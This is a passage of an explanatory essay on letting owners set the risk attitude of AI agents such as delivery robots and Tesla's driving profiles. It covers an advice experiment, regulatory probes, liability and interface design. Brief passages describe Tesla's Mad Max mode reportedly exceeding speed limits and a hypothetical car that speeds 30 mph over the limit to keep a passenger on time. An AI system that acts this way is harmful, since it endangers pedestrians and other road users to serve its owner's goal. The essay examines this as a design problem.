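On a scale where 0 is the conservative recommendation and 1 is the aggressive one, the final portfolios of the two groups differed by 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). This means that 37% of the difference in the advice carried over to people's portfolios. Overall, 81% of people revised their portfolios, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation on average.

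| Measure | Aggressive minus conservative advice | Difference in final portfolios |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 3.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Standard deviation | 6.3 points | 2.1 points |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The Sharpe ratio measures risk-adjusted performance. It divides the return above that of the safest product by the standard deviation. From the product table, it works out as (5.98 − 0.83)/9.58 = 0.54 for the aggressive recommendation and (2.85 − 0.83)/3.32 = 0.61 for the conservative one. The aggressive advice offered more return, but at no better a price in risk. People who moved towards it therefore took on more of both, and their return per unit of risk did not detectably change. (The ratios assume that the products rise and fall independently. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between them,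 the aggressive recommendation has the higher ratio.)

Neither portfolio is a mistake, since each suits a different attitude to risk. But participants were nudged towards one attitude or the other by chance, and had no label showing which. A robot's default risk level could work the same way. Owners might adjust it but stay closer to the factory setting than they would have if they had chosen a level themselves. The experiment concerned a single piece of advice, so applying its result to robots is a guess.

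Half of the participants also read a short rationale. It described both portfolios as balancing high returns with stability, although one was almost three times as volatile as the other. The pass-through was 41% with a rationale and 32% without. This difference is not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 22. So a rationale may make people follow risky advice more closely, and there is no sign that it helped them notice the risk. Krajna and colleagues worried about explanations that fit everything the listener knows and still mislead. These rationales were not dishonest, but a cautious saver would have needed the standard deviations to tell which portfolio to avoid.

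### Tesla's driving profiles

Drivers using Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can already choose how timidly or boldly the car drives. Early versions let them set a maximum speed, but version 14 replaced this with profiles in 2025, as 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) recounts. The five current profiles (Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max) determine how fast the car drives and how often it overtakes or changes lanes.

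Tesla added its Mad Max driving mode in October 2025 and promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in Hurry mode, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

The profiles are named driving styles, and no public source links them to a CVaR level. A bolder profile might have the same risk attitude but give more weight to speed, as in the alternative control that Schneider and colleagues tried on their four-legged robot.

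Some drivers soon reported that Mad Max exceeded posted speed limits. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information and said the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible for driving the vehicle", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). A week earlier, Tesla had reposted a message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic at an incredible pace.

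NHTSA was already investigating FSD for offences such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane, so that investigation is not a finding about Mad Max. It began on October 7, 2025, and covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Tesla's answers to the agency's detailed questions were due in January 2026, but the agency was still extending deadlines in March, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

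Owners have complained that the profiles are unpredictable. Some find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit, and the behaviour can change considerably from one software update to the next. Many want the maximum-speed setting back, and some say they often have to switch the system off because its speed is wrong. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, effectively ruled out restoring the setting, calling it an "anti-pattern", a design that looks helpful but isn't.

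凤凰网 reports that Tesla instead wants to train the system to match the preferences of the people in the car. That would move it from the tool model towards the proxy model. This may call for caution, because students in a driving-simulator study by Basu and colleagues tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did.

Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* describes an update from November 17, 2026, that made the dial on the steering wheel select a profile instead of an exact margin above or below the speed limit. Version 15, which began to reach some owners a few days later, can slow down for speed cameras. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the driver can cancel the slowdown by choosing a faster profile, and after two cancellations at the same camera, the car will no longer slow down there.

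### Who bears the risk?

A bold setting can benefit the owner while endangering other people. Suppose each accident on the delivery robot's short route also causes a pedestrian 60 points of harm that the robot's reward doesn't count. The short route still averages 8 points for the owner, compared with 6 for the long route, so a risk-neutral owner would prefer it. Counting the pedestrian's harm lowers the short route's average to 5, which makes the long route better overall.

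Capping the risk level is an unreliable remedy. In this example, capping α at 0.4 would make the robot take the long route. But suppose only 1% of trips on the short route end in an accident, and each accident does 1,000 points of harm to a pedestrian. With that harm counted, the short route averages −0.4, but a robot with α = 0.4 values it at 9 and takes it, because its reward leaves out the harm. The reward has to include harm to others before any risk level can reliably protect them.

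Caution can even make matters worse, because it applies only to what the reward measures. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is extremely averse to being late. The car calculates that driving 30 mph over the limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, so its caution about the passenger's schedule endangers everybody on the road.

One owner's setting can also affect what others choose. Traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 mph over the limit, so drivers who would rather go slowly have to speed to stay safe. If many owners chose a bold profile, the rest could feel pressure to do the same. Each owner might have a good reason to turn the control up, but all of them could end up with more risk than they wanted.

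Regulators have so far concentrated on the behaviour itself. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that in October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition accusing Tesla's robotaxis, a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, of speeding near schools. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns people who never chose a profile.

*特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回* (枫叶群舞Puzza, 2026), a short news post, reports that a November update in Europe reduced how far the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The post links the change to EU approval of the system. An outsider can easily check a cap on speed, but could not easily check a cap on α.

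### What can others do with the risk level?

Revealing that an agent is cautious can let other people take advantage of it. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 point by stepping out in front of a delivery robot instead of waiting, and loses 100 if the robot hits them. If the robot fails to stop with probability q, the pedestrian gains (1 − q) − 100q points on average by stepping out, which is positive when q is below 1/101, or just under 1%. Pedestrians who know the robot is this reliable therefore have a reason to step out, and the robot will have to stop often.

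Adam Millard-Ball developed this argument for driverless cars in a 2018 paper, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. The paper models a crossing as a game of chicken. From this model, rather than from observing pedestrians, it concludes that they could step out with impunity because the cars would be risk-averse. This might slow the cars so much that fewer people want one, but it might also make city streets more pleasant to walk in.

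Keeping the risk level secret would give little protection on the street, because people can see that a robot always stops. Nobody should accept a robot that deters them by occasionally and deliberately not stopping, which in the example it would have to do about once in 100 encounters.

In bargaining, however, the other side can profit from knowing an agent's risk level. Suppose the long route is closed and a company offers to insure the robot's trips by the short route. An accident leaves the robot 40 points worse off than a delivery, so at a 5% risk the insurer pays out 2 points per trip on average. A risk-neutral robot would pay at most 2 points for this cover. But a robot that maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 values an uninsured trip at −10 and an insured one at 10 minus the fee, so it would pay up to 20. An insurer who knew the robot's α could charge nearly ten times the average payout. Owners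 need to know their agent's risk level, but an agent that negotiates for them should not reveal it to the other side.

### Does control make the user responsible?

A developer who lets users choose the risk level may also hope to shift blame to them. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that users who make an informed choice take on some responsibility for it. But they warn against arrangements that make people legally liable for harm they had no real chance to prevent.

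The main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez, the test driver, was supposed to supervise the car and had driven the route more than 70 times. Federal investigators named distraction by a phone as the probable cause. But Vasquez believed an automatic braking system was on, when Uber had disabled it, and the car sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. Vasquez was the only party charged, and later accepted a plea deal.

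NHTSA raised the same issue with Tesla. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened. Tesla must also report how much time passed between the first alert and the violation.

Tesla's profiles look weak by this standard. Owners still pay the speeding tickets, but they can no longer set a maximum speed, and an update can change what a profile does. Drivers can brake at any time, which gives them real control, but only if they are paying attention. The version 15 release notes list "decreasing strictness" of driver monitoring in the faster profiles as an improvement, so the car monitors drivers less strictly in the modes that leave them the least time to react. Tesla may have found the stricter monitoring unnecessary, but the notes give no evidence for that.

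A system's name also affects what people think they are responsible for. In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). In the US it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a written record of an agent's risk attitude. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to document what the system is designed to optimise for and the relevance of its parameters. For an agent trained on CVaR, that should cover both the objective and α, although the Act does not mention risk measures.

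However, this documentation is for regulators, not the public. Organisations that use a high-risk system get separate instructions on its capabilities, limits and known risks. The Act largely exempts cars from these duties, leaving them to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so it would not require Tesla to document Mad Max in this way.

The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the date its rules would start to apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

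### Designing the control

Here is how five designs might look for the delivery robot. The wording is only a proposal, and a product could combine several of the designs.

| Design | What the owner sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named profiles | Careful, Normal, Quick | The names promise nothing definite |
| A number | α = 0.25 | Equal steps have unequal effects |
| Examples of outcomes | "In 100 trips: about 5 accidents, average return 8" | True only for the conditions tested |
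| Bounded range | A slider that stops at α = 0.4 | Cannot make up for harm that the reward omits |
| Safe default | Careful, until the owner changes it | Costs bolder owners some return |

Showing the risk level as a number, such as "α = 0.47", would suggest more precision and control than anyone has. On this route, the slider has only two distinct effects. Moving α from 0.55 to 0.45 changes every trip, but moving it from 0.9 to 0.6 changes nothing. If accidents fell to one trip in 100, the switch would happen at 0.1 instead. Even the company knows the switching level only roughly, since an estimate from 1,000 trips could easily be off by 0.1.

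Examples of outcomes avoid this problem, and investment firms already use them. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table that the broker Charles Schwab published for ordinary savers:

| Portfolio | Average yearly return, 1970–2014 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 8.1% | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 9.4% | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 10.0% | 44.4% |

A saver can see that the last 0.6 points of return came with a considerably larger possible loss, without knowing what a standard deviation is. For a travel assistant, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest publishing the share of missed flights, the average time spent in airports and the range of expenses. For the delivery robot, the obvious equivalents are accidents, average return and delivery time.

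Such records are a strong argument for letting users choose from a menu of risk profiles instead of copying each user's own attitude. If 1,000 robots with the same profile make 250 trips each per year, the company sees 250,000 trips, and an accident that happens once in 1,000 trips will occur about 250 times. A robot with a unique attitude makes only 250 trips and has a 78% chance of having no such accident. Its attitude would suit its owner very well, but there would be almost no evidence of how dangerous the robot is.

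The company could also ask for feedback when something goes wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent should tell the user how likely a bad outcome was and ask whether to keep making decisions of that kind. After an accident, the robot's message could read, "About 1 in 20 trips on this route ends like this. Should the robot keep using it?" The answer would be much more informative than a star rating, which mostly measures luck. But an owner who has just paid for repairs will probably answer more cautiously than usual, so it would be fairer to also ask after some uneventful trips.

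For a robot that shares the pavement with other people, the best combination is probably a short menu of profiles with a cautious default, a published record for each profile, and limits on speed and accident rates that no profile can exceed. Nobody has tested this combination with owners of a risk-sensitive robot. The company should also tell owners before installing an update that changes how a profile behaves, such as one that makes "Careful" take the short route more often, because they chose the profile for its behaviour.
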